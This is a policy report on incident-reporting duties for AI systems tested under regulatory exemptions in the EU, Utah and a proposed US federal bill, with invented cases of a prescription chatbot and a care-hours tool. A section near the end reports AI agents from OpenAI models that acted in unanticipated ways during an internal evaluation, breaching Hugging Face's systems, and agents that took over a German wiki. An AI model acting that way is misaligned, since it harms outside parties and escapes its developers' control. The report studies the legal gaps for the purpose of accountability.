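# Reporting harm from AI systems tested under regulatory exemptions

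## What an exemption waives and what counts as an incident

A regulatory exemption is official relief from a rule that would otherwise apply to a product. Governments grant exemptions for AI systems so that firms can try them on real patients, borrowers or road users before the systems meet every ordinary requirement. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that Utah has one such agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company that uses AI to streamline prescription refills. Spain opened a national test programme in 2025. It began with twelve systems that European Union law classes as high-risk, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Some of these tests will hurt people, and who finds out depends largely on the reporting duties attached to the exemption. Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that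 few empirical studies have examined how well such programmes work.

The modern regulatory sandbox comes from British finance. In *FinTech Futures* (2015), Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, suggested that financial regulators borrow the clinical trial from medicine. Firms would test new products with real customers, subject to ethical approval, an agreed protocol, provisional licensing and detailed oversight. That November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, turned the suggestion into a plan. Its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) described a "safe space" for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Applications first opened on 9 May 2016, according to JD Supra's *FinTech launch of FCA sandbox*. In 2024, Ahern listed financial sandboxes in nineteen of the EU's 27 member states.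 The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

### The forms of exemption

The British scheme already contained most of the forms that AI exemptions take today, because firms came to it with different problems. A start-up without a licence could not test at all, because providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence, as Ferguson (2016) noted in a presentation for the FCA. For such firms the regulator created a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. This is a test permit, which leaves the ban on unlicensed activity in place, much like the permits road authorities give companies to run driverless cars on public streets.

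Firms that already held a licence were more worried about being punished later. The FCA offered them a "no enforcement action letter", a promise not to take enforcement action over the test as long as the firm kept to the agreed conditions. It would issue one only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements, so the letter mainly reassured firms that they were complying. If a test would clearly break a rule, the firm needed a waiver, and the FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law. The letter bound only the FCA, so the firm was still liable to its customers, but the FCA warned that both letters and waivers might make it harder for customers to claim damages for breach of statutory duty.

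The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, lets a firm that signs an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy use its system "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it. The first term lasts at most twelve months, and the office may extend it twice, by twelve months each time. Every requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies. The agreement also sets limits, which may cover the number and type of users and the area, and the office audits the firm while the agreement is in force.

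A proposed federal version, U.S. Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), would exempt firms offering AI products to consumers from the "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements" of the federal rules they name in their applications. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme, and the agency responsible for each rule would decide whether to waive it. If an agency missed its deadline, it would be presumed not to object. The waivers would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.

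The EU's AI sandboxes share a name with the British one but cannot relax legal rules, which Ahern counts among the reasons firms may stay away from them. They offer protection from fines instead. Under *Article 57*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities impose no administrative fines for infringing the Act on a firm that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The firm is still liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend the test. In effect, this is closer to the FCA's letter than to Utah's waiver. The 2026 amendments added one narrow exception to the principle that legal rules continue to apply. *Article 60a* covers real-world testing of AI inside products that have their own sector laws, and it lifts the requirements of those laws as far as the test needs.

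The last form of exemption requires no application. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, so a firm that moves from laboratory testing to testing with the public needs another route.

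| Form | Relief | People exposed | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox (EU AI Act) | Fines under the Act; rules and liability stay | Members of the public, if the plan includes real-world testing | National authority |
| Statutory waiver (Utah) | The laws or rules named in the agreement | Users, within agreed limits | State AI office, with the relevant agency |
| Enforcement-relief letter (UK) | The risk of action by the regulator | Customers in the test | FCA |
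| Test permit (UK restricted authorisation) | Part of what a full licence demands | Customers in the test | FCA |
| Research exclusion (EU AI Act) | The whole Act, before market entry | Nobody outside development, in principle | None under the Act |

The word "sandbox" causes confusion because software engineers also use it for an isolated computing environment, in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. News reports in 2026 of AI models "escaping sandboxes" refer to those environments, not to regulatory sandboxes. The FCA used the word in a similar sense when it proposed a "virtual sandbox", where firms would test on public or shared data without entering the real market. It judged that this posed no risk to consumers. This report covers regulatory sandboxes because they can pose such a risk.

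### What the public gets in return

Much of ordinary regulation applies before a product reaches anyone. Under the AI Act, a firm must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. An exemption postpones or reduces these checks, so the assurance has to come from observing the system while people use it during the test.

Walport's comparison with the clinical trial makes the exchange explicit, since patients in a trial take an unapproved drug under a protocol that exists to catch what goes wrong. The FCA kept part of that structure. The firm and the regulator would agree in advance on the test's limits, outcome measures, safeguards and reporting requirements, and the firm would submit a final report. Some safeguards moved a check to a later point. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* records that in the first two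 rounds of tests these included a second review of automated financial advice by a qualified human adviser.

Not every exemption states the bargain so clearly. The Utah Code says its programme exists to study the risks and benefits of AI and produce findings for legislation, which amounts to a promise to learn. The U.S. Senate bill lists its purposes as product development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. It asks applicants to explain how they would mitigate foreseeable risks, but learning about safety is not among its stated aims. Outsiders can still judge such a law by the bargain, though its drafters might reject that standard. They could reply that the ordinary rule was a poor fit for the technology and did little for safety. That may be true of a given rule, but it implies that little safety is lost when the rule is waived, and only observing the test can show whether that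 is so.

The observations are also used after the test. In the EU, the supervisor writes an exit report on each sandbox project. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authorities and bodies that later assess the system must take this report "positively into account" to speed up approval. If the supervisor never learns of an incident, the report cannot include it, and the system goes into its final assessment with a better record than it should have.

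### An invented example

A hypothetical firm whose chatbot renews prescriptions helps to keep the terms apart. State law requires a licensed clinician to approve each renewal, and the state waives that requirement for two years. Patients write to the chatbot, which checks their requests against their records and sends the renewals to a pharmacy. It handles 20,000 renewals over the two years. The example and its figures are invented and don't describe Doctronic or any other real company, but the two-year term matches the first period in the Senate bill, or Utah's twelve months with one extension.

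Suppose the chatbot renews a blood thinner at twice the patient's usual dose. If the pharmacist spots the error and corrects it, the event is a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. If the patient takes the tablets for a few days and bruises easily until a relative notices the label, it is an incident, an event in which the tested system caused harm or contributed to it. If the patient bleeds internally and nearly dies, it is a serious incident, one above a legal threshold of severity. The chatbot made the same mistake in all three cases, and the outcome depended on the pharmacist's attention and the patient's luck, so near misses are worth collecting even though nobody was hurt.

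### Where the law draws the line

The AI Act has its own threshold. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 49 defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- an infringement of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
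- serious harm to the environment or to property.

The definition covers harm caused indirectly, so a bleed can count even if the chatbot only wrote the wrong prescription and a pharmacist filled it. The third result is not limited to serious cases, so if the chatbot worked in the EU and unlawfully turned away patients of one ethnic group, the infringement alone could meet the definition. A few days of bruising probably would not, because harm to health has to be serious. The definition does not say how much harm to health is serious, so a firm has to judge that for its own product, at least at first.

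Near misses fall outside the definition, which requires that the system "leads to" a result. The definition also does not list pure financial loss separately, so an authority would have to treat it as harm to property for it to count. The U.S. Senate bill is narrower on this point. It defines a "risk of economic damage" as a risk of "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. On a plain reading, this excludes savings lost to bad automated advice, though the bill's separate category of unfair or deceptive practices might cover some of those cases.

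The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that drafts common standards, defines incidents more broadly. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls an event that leads to actual harm an "AI incident". Harm includes any injury or damage to health, harm to communities, and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The paper calls potential harm an "AI hazard". According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a serious hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. A chatbot with an outdated list of drug interactions is therefore a hazard even before it has answered any patients, whereas a near miss is an event that has already happened.

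The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the Act in July 2026, changing the definition of a safety component and adding two definitions of company size, but the definition of "serious incident," which sets the legal threshold, has not changed.

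### Three audiences

Once somebody has recognised an incident, the firm may have to tell three audiences, which need different things. Notification means telling the supervisor, the authority that granted the exemption or oversees the test. The supervisor needs to hear quickly and in detail because it can halt the test.

Affected people need to know that an AI system was involved and that the state had relaxed a rule. Otherwise they may never connect the harm with the test or seek treatment or compensation. The AI Act calls a person who participates in real-world testing a "subject" and defines informed consent for subjects, but a test can also affect other people. If the chatbot renews a sedative at the wrong strength and the patient drives into a cyclist, the cyclist is affected without having consented to the test. The FCA considered requiring informed consent "as in clinical trials" but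 preferred to settle protections case by case. It reasoned that less sophisticated customers might not understand how their rights were limited, and that cautious ones would opt out and distort the results. Where other safeguards were sufficient, it was prepared to consider tests on customers who were unaware of them. This can avoid the distortion, but customers who do not know they are in a test cannot report harm from it.

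The third audience is the public, including legislators, researchers, rival firms and the next state that considers a similar waiver. These readers need to know what went wrong, how often, and out of how many uses, but they rarely need a patient's details. Under the laws, they usually get a different document from the one the supervisor receives. Utah's AI office reports each year to a committee of the legislature. In the EU, national authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of those reports, which cover incidents among other topics. The exit report on a particular system becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree. In the invented case, the firm could notify the state of the internal bleed within hours while the patient still believed that a doctor had approved the renewal, and a neighbouring state considering the same waiver might find no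 record of the bleed.

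## What the European Union requires firms to report

In the EU, a firm can face a strict deadline for reporting a harm or no duty to report it, depending on where the test took place. Suppose a company builds a tool that sets how many hours of home care a town gives each resident. The tool cuts the daily nurse visits of a woman with diabetes, who misses insulin doses and ends up in intensive care. This case suits the AI Act better than the prescription chatbot does because the Act lists tools that decide on public benefits as high-risk, whereas EU law would probably treat the chatbot as a medical device. For devices, Article 73(10) limits incident reports under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights, and firms report harm to patients under separate device law.

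The company could make this mistake in four settings.

| Setting | Whom the company must tell | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox test on old case files | The supervisor, if the sandbox plan requires it | Whatever the plan sets | An annual report on the sandbox, or an abstract |
| Sandbox test on real residents | The market surveillance authority, on the more convincing reading of the Act | 15 days at most, or 10 if she dies | An annual report on the sandbox, or an abstract |
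| Test on real residents outside a sandbox | The market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, or 10 if she dies | Nothing, unless the company consents |
| Internal evaluation that goes wrong | Often nobody under the Act | Often none | Nothing |

### The duty after launch

The deadlines come from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems already on the EU market. A company must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices products on sale) in the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

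The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the company may send an incomplete first report and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later analysis of the causes.

All of this assumes that the company finds out about the harm. A nurse or a hospital would notice the woman's condition long before a software supplier did, and might not connect it with a change in her care plan. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system, here the town, to tell the supplier and the authority immediately after identifying a serious incident. But legislators have postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26, so for now the company depends on whatever reporting its contract with the town requires.

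The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 and published a draft that September. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A wrong calculation of care hours easily fits these examples. It is harder to say when the result is serious enough to report, and DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident.

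Latham & Watkins, another law firm, puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, which have priority in many sandboxes, the cap is the lower of the two amounts.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July, gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of certain AI systems. These include most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform many kinds of task. The developer reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the woman lives in Portugal and the representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform Ireland but does not have to inform Portugal.

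### Which rules apply now

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but few products on sale have to comply with it yet. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system on sale is legally high-risk yet.

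Article 111 gives sellers a stronger argument. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those dates from everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private firm that starts selling a high-risk hiring tool today could avoid the reporting duty for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. The care tool's exemption would end sooner, because suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

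Tests get no such grace period. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that the new provisions on real-world testing and sandboxes began to apply on 2 August 2026. A test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as placing a system on the market, so the exemption for older products cannot cover it. Article 60, which governs tests outside sandboxes, also refers directly to the uses in Annex III. This weakens the argument that no system is high-risk yet. A company that tries the care tool on a few hundred residents in December 2026 therefore has a firmer duty to report than a competitor that already sells such a tool.

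### Real residents, no sandbox

Article 60(7) requires a company that tests a high-risk system on the public to report any serious incident to the national market surveillance authority "in accordance with Article 73". The woman's stay in intensive care therefore starts the same 15-day limit that would apply to a product on sale. The company must also mitigate the problem immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system when a test ends this way. It must also inform the authority of any suspension and of the final results.

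Other conditions in Article 60 make it more likely that someone will notice the harm. The authority must approve the test, though in many countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The authority may also inspect without warning. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Residents must give informed consent after being told, among other things, how to ask for the tool's decisions to be reversed, and the company must be able to reverse them. The town could restore the woman's visits after a complaint, but she would already have spent days without insulin. Neither Article 60 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell her afterwards that the tool caused the gap in her care.

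The public learns even less. The company registers the test in an EU database, including any suspension and the reasons for it, but only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. The Act also does not require authorities to publish incident reports. If another town later tried the same tool, its residents could search the public part of the database and find no record of the first test.

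The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but those products' own testing rules still apply. A separate provision, Article 60a, covers AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. It lets member states allow real-world tests if they first adopt a national framework and notify the Commission of it. The framework must include the reporting duty in Article 60(7), with reports going to the authority for the relevant industry instead of the market surveillance authority.

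A firm testing an AI braking system would have to file a report only because the national framework must incorporate Article 60(7), which uses the deadlines in Article 73. Article 73 does not otherwise apply to such products. The framework does not have to include two of Article 60's other conditions, registration in the EU database and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. Requiring reversibility makes little sense for a braking system, because braking cannot be undone. The case for dropping registration is weaker, because authorities in other countries can learn of a test even from a register closed to the public.

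### Real residents in a sandbox

The duty to report is less clear when the company tests the tool on residents inside a sandbox. The reporting rule in Article 60 covers testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes", and the one in Article 73 covers products on the market. Under the Act's definition of real-world testing, a test does not count as putting a product on the market if it meets the conditions of Article 60 or of Article 57, which governs sandboxes. Read literally, these provisions mean that neither reporting rule applies to the woman's case. The company would have to report to the supervisor only what the two agreed on in the sandbox plan before the test.

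Article 76(2) supports the opposite reading. Where a sandbox includes real-world testing, market surveillance authorities must verify compliance with Article 60 as part of supervising the sandbox. They may relax two of that article's conditions, on the length of the test and the protection of vulnerable participants. Serious incident reporting is not one of these, so the authorities presumably have to insist on it. The 2026 amendments left this paragraph unchanged. The amendments also require the sandbox plan to incorporate the real-world testing plan from Article 60, which brings the two regimes closer together. On balance, the company has to report the woman's injury within the usual deadlines, although no provision states this outright and a company could misread the law in good faith.

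Article 60 leaves part of the gap open. It covers only high-risk systems, but a sandbox can admit others. If a firm used a sandbox to test a wellness chatbot that was not high-risk, and a user came to serious harm by following its advice, only the plan would determine whether the firm had to notify the supervisor. For every kind of system, the plan also determines whether the firm must report near misses and lesser injuries.

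The plan also affects whether a company can be fined for hiding harm, because the company must follow the plan to be protected from fines. If the plan requires the company to report any hospital admission within a day, a company that hides the woman's case breaks the plan and can lose the protection. If the plan does not mention reporting, the company could infringe Article 60 and still argue that it deserves relief from the fine. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the protection can also extend beyond the AI Act. For example, if a data protection authority actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance, the company also escapes fines under data protection law.

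The European Commission had an opportunity to settle the question in the detailed sandbox rules it must adopt under Article 58 of the EU AI Act. These rules cover the exit report, the terms for participants and the governance of sandboxes. The Commission opened its draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) for comment in December 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, submitted formal comments in March 2026. EDPS (2026) describes the draft's aim as common rules for all AI sandboxes.

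Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reports that the Commission adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Its recitals, the paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law, call for a sandbox plan that specifies "the relevant risk management safeguards" and for firms to know and accept the terms before they enter. The recitals do not mention incidents. A supervisor can interpret "safeguards" to include a notification procedure, but a firm that would prefer not to have one can interpret the phrase more narrowly.

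Under the recitals, supervisors should use common templates from the European AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, and should depart from them only where strictly necessary. If the template for sandbox plans included a reporting clause that covered near misses and systems that are not high-risk, the clause would reach sandboxes throughout the EU without another amendment to the Act.

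Data protection law still applies in a sandbox, and it does more than the AI Act to inform the people affected. If the test leaked the woman's medical file, the organisation responsible for the data would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and would also have to tell her if the leak put her at high risk. The AI Act creates no comparable duty towards a person whom a system has injured, so she would be less certain to hear about the software error that put her in hospital.

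### Old case files

A company can also use a sandbox to run the tool on old case files. If the tool wrongly cuts care hours there, no resident loses a visit, so no serious incident occurs and no statutory deadline starts to run. The mistake is still a warning of what would happen with real residents, and the company can learn from it before anyone is harmed.

Article 57(11) requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development and testing in a sandbox. If no effective mitigation is possible, the supervisor may temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the firm's participation, and must inform the AI Office if it does. However, the article does not expressly require the firm to report what it has found. A supervisor that wants these findings has to ask for them in the sandbox plan or examine the results directly.

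### What sandboxes publish

The supervisor's annual report on a sandbox must cover "incidents", not specifically "serious" incidents, so the supervisor could include errors on paper as well as a hospital stay. But if the supervisor publishes only an abstract, Article 57 does not require the abstract to cover incidents. The public record will also start late, because the amendments gave member states an extra year to open a sandbox and the first report is due a year after it opens. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first report will be due in August 2028.

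The exit report on an individual test should contain more detail, since it covers the activities, the results and the lessons. It can't be published without the company's consent, and even the Commission and the AI Board need that consent to see it. This requirement fits awkwardly with the recitals of the implementing regulation, which argue that sharing the results of specific projects would benefit everyone. Companies have more reason to consent when their tests went well, so the published reports will probably make sandbox tests look safer than they are.

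Differences between countries could add to the problem. Marcelin warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others and that firms might choose less stringent sandboxes. A firm that expects trouble could pick a supervisor that asks few questions about incidents, and that country's annual report would look reassuring. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, so outsiders at least know whose reports to look for.

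On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a Council Recommendation that sets common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, encourages authorities to exchange experience, and gives guidance on collecting and analysing results. The newspaper lists conditions for participants, including eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidentiality and a strategy for bringing the product to market. It does not list incident reporting, although a supervisor can hardly stop a harmful experiment without knowing about the harm.

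The Recommendation will probably have little direct effect on AI sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's September proposal as seemingly modest and non-binding, but also as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Commission explained, in a statement reproduced by Europalov, that the proposal was for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, and the AI Act already covers AI sandboxes. The principles may matter more for national programmes that, unlike the AI Act's sandboxes, suspend legal requirements during a test.

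### When an internal evaluation reaches the outside world

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on the assumption that a laboratory test affects nobody outside the laboratory. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 test at OpenAI that affected another company. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation.

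*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act should change to cover technology still in testing. It is difficult to argue that the exclusion already stops applying once a test affects somebody else's computers. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines that as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, with a view to gathering reliable data. Agents that break out of a closed environment and attack another company are hardly serving their intended purpose, and nobody planned to gather data from Hugging Face.

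The Act places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, adds deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives them as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

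The duties in Article 55, however, begin when a model reaches the market. TNW reports OpenAI's statement that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. A second model was also involved, and it may be enough to trigger the duty if it had been released. Arnold and Llerena identify it as GPT-5.6 Sol and call only the other model unreleased, but MLex refers to "unreleased models" in the plural. Herbosch concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That conclusion is easy to defend if a released model took part in July, since a developer could have the same accident next year using only unreleased models. The duty to report would then depend on which models were in the test rather than on how much damage they did.

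In a later case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about AI agents that took over a German wiki. TNW notes that nothing was stolen, that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and that nobody has said which obligation the report came under. It argues that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. The law may not have required OpenAI to report this event, which resembles a near miss, and regulators cannot count on other developers to report similar events unless they have to.

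The Commission has begun to test its powers over incidents at AI labs (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

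The exclusion is more complete for a smaller company. Suppose the maker of the care tool tests it on a copy of the town's records, but a configuration error causes the tool to change the real ones. The woman loses her visits and falls ill, as in the other settings. The tool is not on the market, nobody planned a real-world test, and the company did not develop a general-purpose model, so none of the Act's reporting duties clearly applies. The town might have to notify the data protection authority, because an accidental change to personal records can count as a data breach. That report would concern the security of her file, so the authority might never learn that she had been in intensive care.

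## What waiver laws in the United States and other countries require

Most doubts about reporting in the EU concern which tests the duty covers, while in the United States the duty differs from one waiver law to the next. The federal SANDBOX Act, which Congress has not passed, would give firms 72 hours to report a harm. Texas requires a report every quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Utah leaves reporting requirements to the agreement it signs with each firm. The invented prescription chatbot, which renews a blood thinner at twice the patient's usual dose, helps show what each law would require firms to report.

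### When the 72 hours begin

The federal bill, archived in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), has the most detailed incident clause. The clause appears twice in the bill. Every agreement between a firm and the government must include it, and it also binds the firm directly. The firm must notify the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the head of any agency whose rule is involved, "not later than 72 hours after the incident occurs".

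Suppose the chatbot sends the wrong renewal to the pharmacy on a Monday and the patient bleeds internally a week later. If the incident is the faulty renewal, the deadline passes on Thursday, four days before the bleed. If the incident is the bleed, the firm has until the Thursday after it, but doctors may need longer than that to work out the cause, and the bill does not require them to tell the firm. Under either reading, the firm can miss the deadline without knowing it had anything to report. *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, from the law firm Steptoe, warns that this timing "could lead to technical violations".

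The Congressional Record (2022) contains an earlier waiver proposal, for goods, services and projects in general, with the same 72-hour deadline as the bill, starting at the same moment. According to congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act*, a summary of another federal waiver bill, firms in that programme would also have to file incident reports within 72 hours. Drafters seem to have copied the clause from bill to bill. It suits accidents that are immediately obvious better than software errors that surface a week later in somebody's home.

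A deadline that runs from the event has the advantage that a firm cannot gain time by failing to look, and nobody has to prove when it found out. The AI Act's deadlines, which run from the moment the firm learns of the incident, are easier to meet but give more time to a firm that monitors its product badly. Under the American clause, however, even a firm that monitors well could be late, because its records would at best show the wrong dose, not the bleed.

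### Which harms count

The bill sets no threshold of severity for harm to health. The few days of bruising would count here, though they would probably fall short of the AI Act's definition. The bill is narrower about who must be harmed, because the clause covers "the health and safety of a consumer" and the bill does not define "consumer". If a patient on the wrong sedative drives into a cyclist, the firm could argue that the cyclist was not a consumer. This part of the clause does not cover near misses, because the incident has to result in harm.

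It is less clear whether the clause covers financial loss. For example, a budgeting assistant being tested by a firm could send a customer's tax payment to the wrong account, leaving the customer with $4,000 in penalties. The clause covers "economic damage", but the bill doesn't define that term. It does define "risk of economic damage", which it limits to physical harm.

The firm would argue that the two phrases mean the same thing. The bill uses the same three categories (health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices) for applications, agency reviews and incident reports, so the meaning of the economic category should not change between stages. On that reading, a firm must report a system that overheats a boiler and scorches a kitchen, but not the budgeting assistant's mistake.

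The customer could answer that economic damage ordinarily means losing money, and that the drafters could have defined the term if they wanted a narrower meaning. The 2022 proposal also covered only "severe economic damage", and the AI bill omits "severe", which suggests that its drafters wanted more reports. The customer's reading is more natural, but the firm's argument is plausible enough that a lawyer could advise it not to report.

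The firm might still have to report the loss as an unfair practice. The bill takes its definition of that term from federal consumer law, under which a substantial loss of money can be unfair if customers could not reasonably have avoided it. But to report the loss on this ground, the firm would have to conclude within three days that its own conduct was unlawful. The bill does not assure firms, as the European Commission does, that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

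### What a silent firm risks

If the director finds that a firm has broken its agreement, the firm gets 30 days to correct the problem, and the director may extend this by 30 days at a time. The director may revoke the waiver only after that time runs out. A firm cannot undo a missed deadline, so correcting it presumably means sending the notice late. A firm that hid the bleed until an official asked about it could send the notice within the grace period and keep its waiver.

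A much harsher part of the bill protects the firm from fines and prosecution under the waived rules only while it complies with the agreement, and does not delay the loss of that protection until the 30 days are over. On a plain reading, an agency could penalise the firm on the fourth day after an incident, even if the firm had not yet heard of it. If the firm learned of the bleed in the second week and reported it, the report would also be evidence of the firm's breach. Patients keep their existing right to sue for actual damages throughout.

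A test can continue after a firm reports harm. The director must renew a waiver on request unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm has failed to correct a breach. A series of injuries, all reported on time, is not in itself a ground for refusing renewal, although the director could treat it as a material change.

### What the public would learn from the federal programme

Before and during the test, the firm must post a public notice that the product is on trial and may not work as intended. The notice must also state that the firm remains liable for damage and tell consumers where in the federal government they can complain. A patient who read the notice would know more than many people in a European test.

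The notice must also cover the risks that the agency identified when it approved the waiver, but the firm does not have to add dangers that emerge later. If a waiver takes effect because the agency missed its deadline, there may be no official list of risks to post. The firm also has no duty to tell an injured patient what happened or to publish an account of the incident.

The director learns more from the three reports the firm files over a two-year waiver, one 40 days after the start, one 30 days after the halfway point and one 30 days before the end. Each describes any adverse incident, what the firm did to repair the harm, and any unexpected risks. It also gives the number of consumers, a rough measure of exposure. For the chatbot this measure would be very rough, because 20,000 renewals could mean 20,000 patients with one renewal each or 1,000 patients with twenty.

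Congress would receive an annual report describing any harm to the public, with "all applicant, Director, and agency materials related to the Program" attached. Read literally, that would include every incident notice. But the bill does not expressly require anyone to publish the report, and firms would not have to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information to the public.

The director must also send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal because firms were "able to operate safely without those covered provisions". This list does go into the public record. It must show how often agencies waived each rule and why they refused other requests, but it does not have to mention incidents. Congress could then vote on the changes under a fast procedure that allows no amendments. If firms failed to notice or report the harm from a waiver, legislators could permanently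 repeal the rule, believing it was unnecessary.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. The latest action listed on LegisLetter's *S. 2750* page is the Senate's referral of the bill to the Commerce Committee on 10 September 2025. Cruz chairs that committee, and Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes him as possibly the most influential senator on AI. Even so, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, shows only one enacted AI law, on sexual deepfakes.

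The Senate Commerce Committee's press release announcing the bill, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, promises simpler regulation "while preserving accountability". But a September 2026 report from the think tank Center for American Progress, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's reporting clauses are stricter than anything now in the Texas or Utah statutes, which partly supports the sponsor's description.

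Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so a sponsor would have to introduce this one again. Londono (2026) wrote in November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation while the administration prefers a light touch. Given that disagreement, a broad waiver programme looks unlikely to pass. The incident clause may well return in another bill because drafters have already reused it often.

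### Utah leaves it to the agreement

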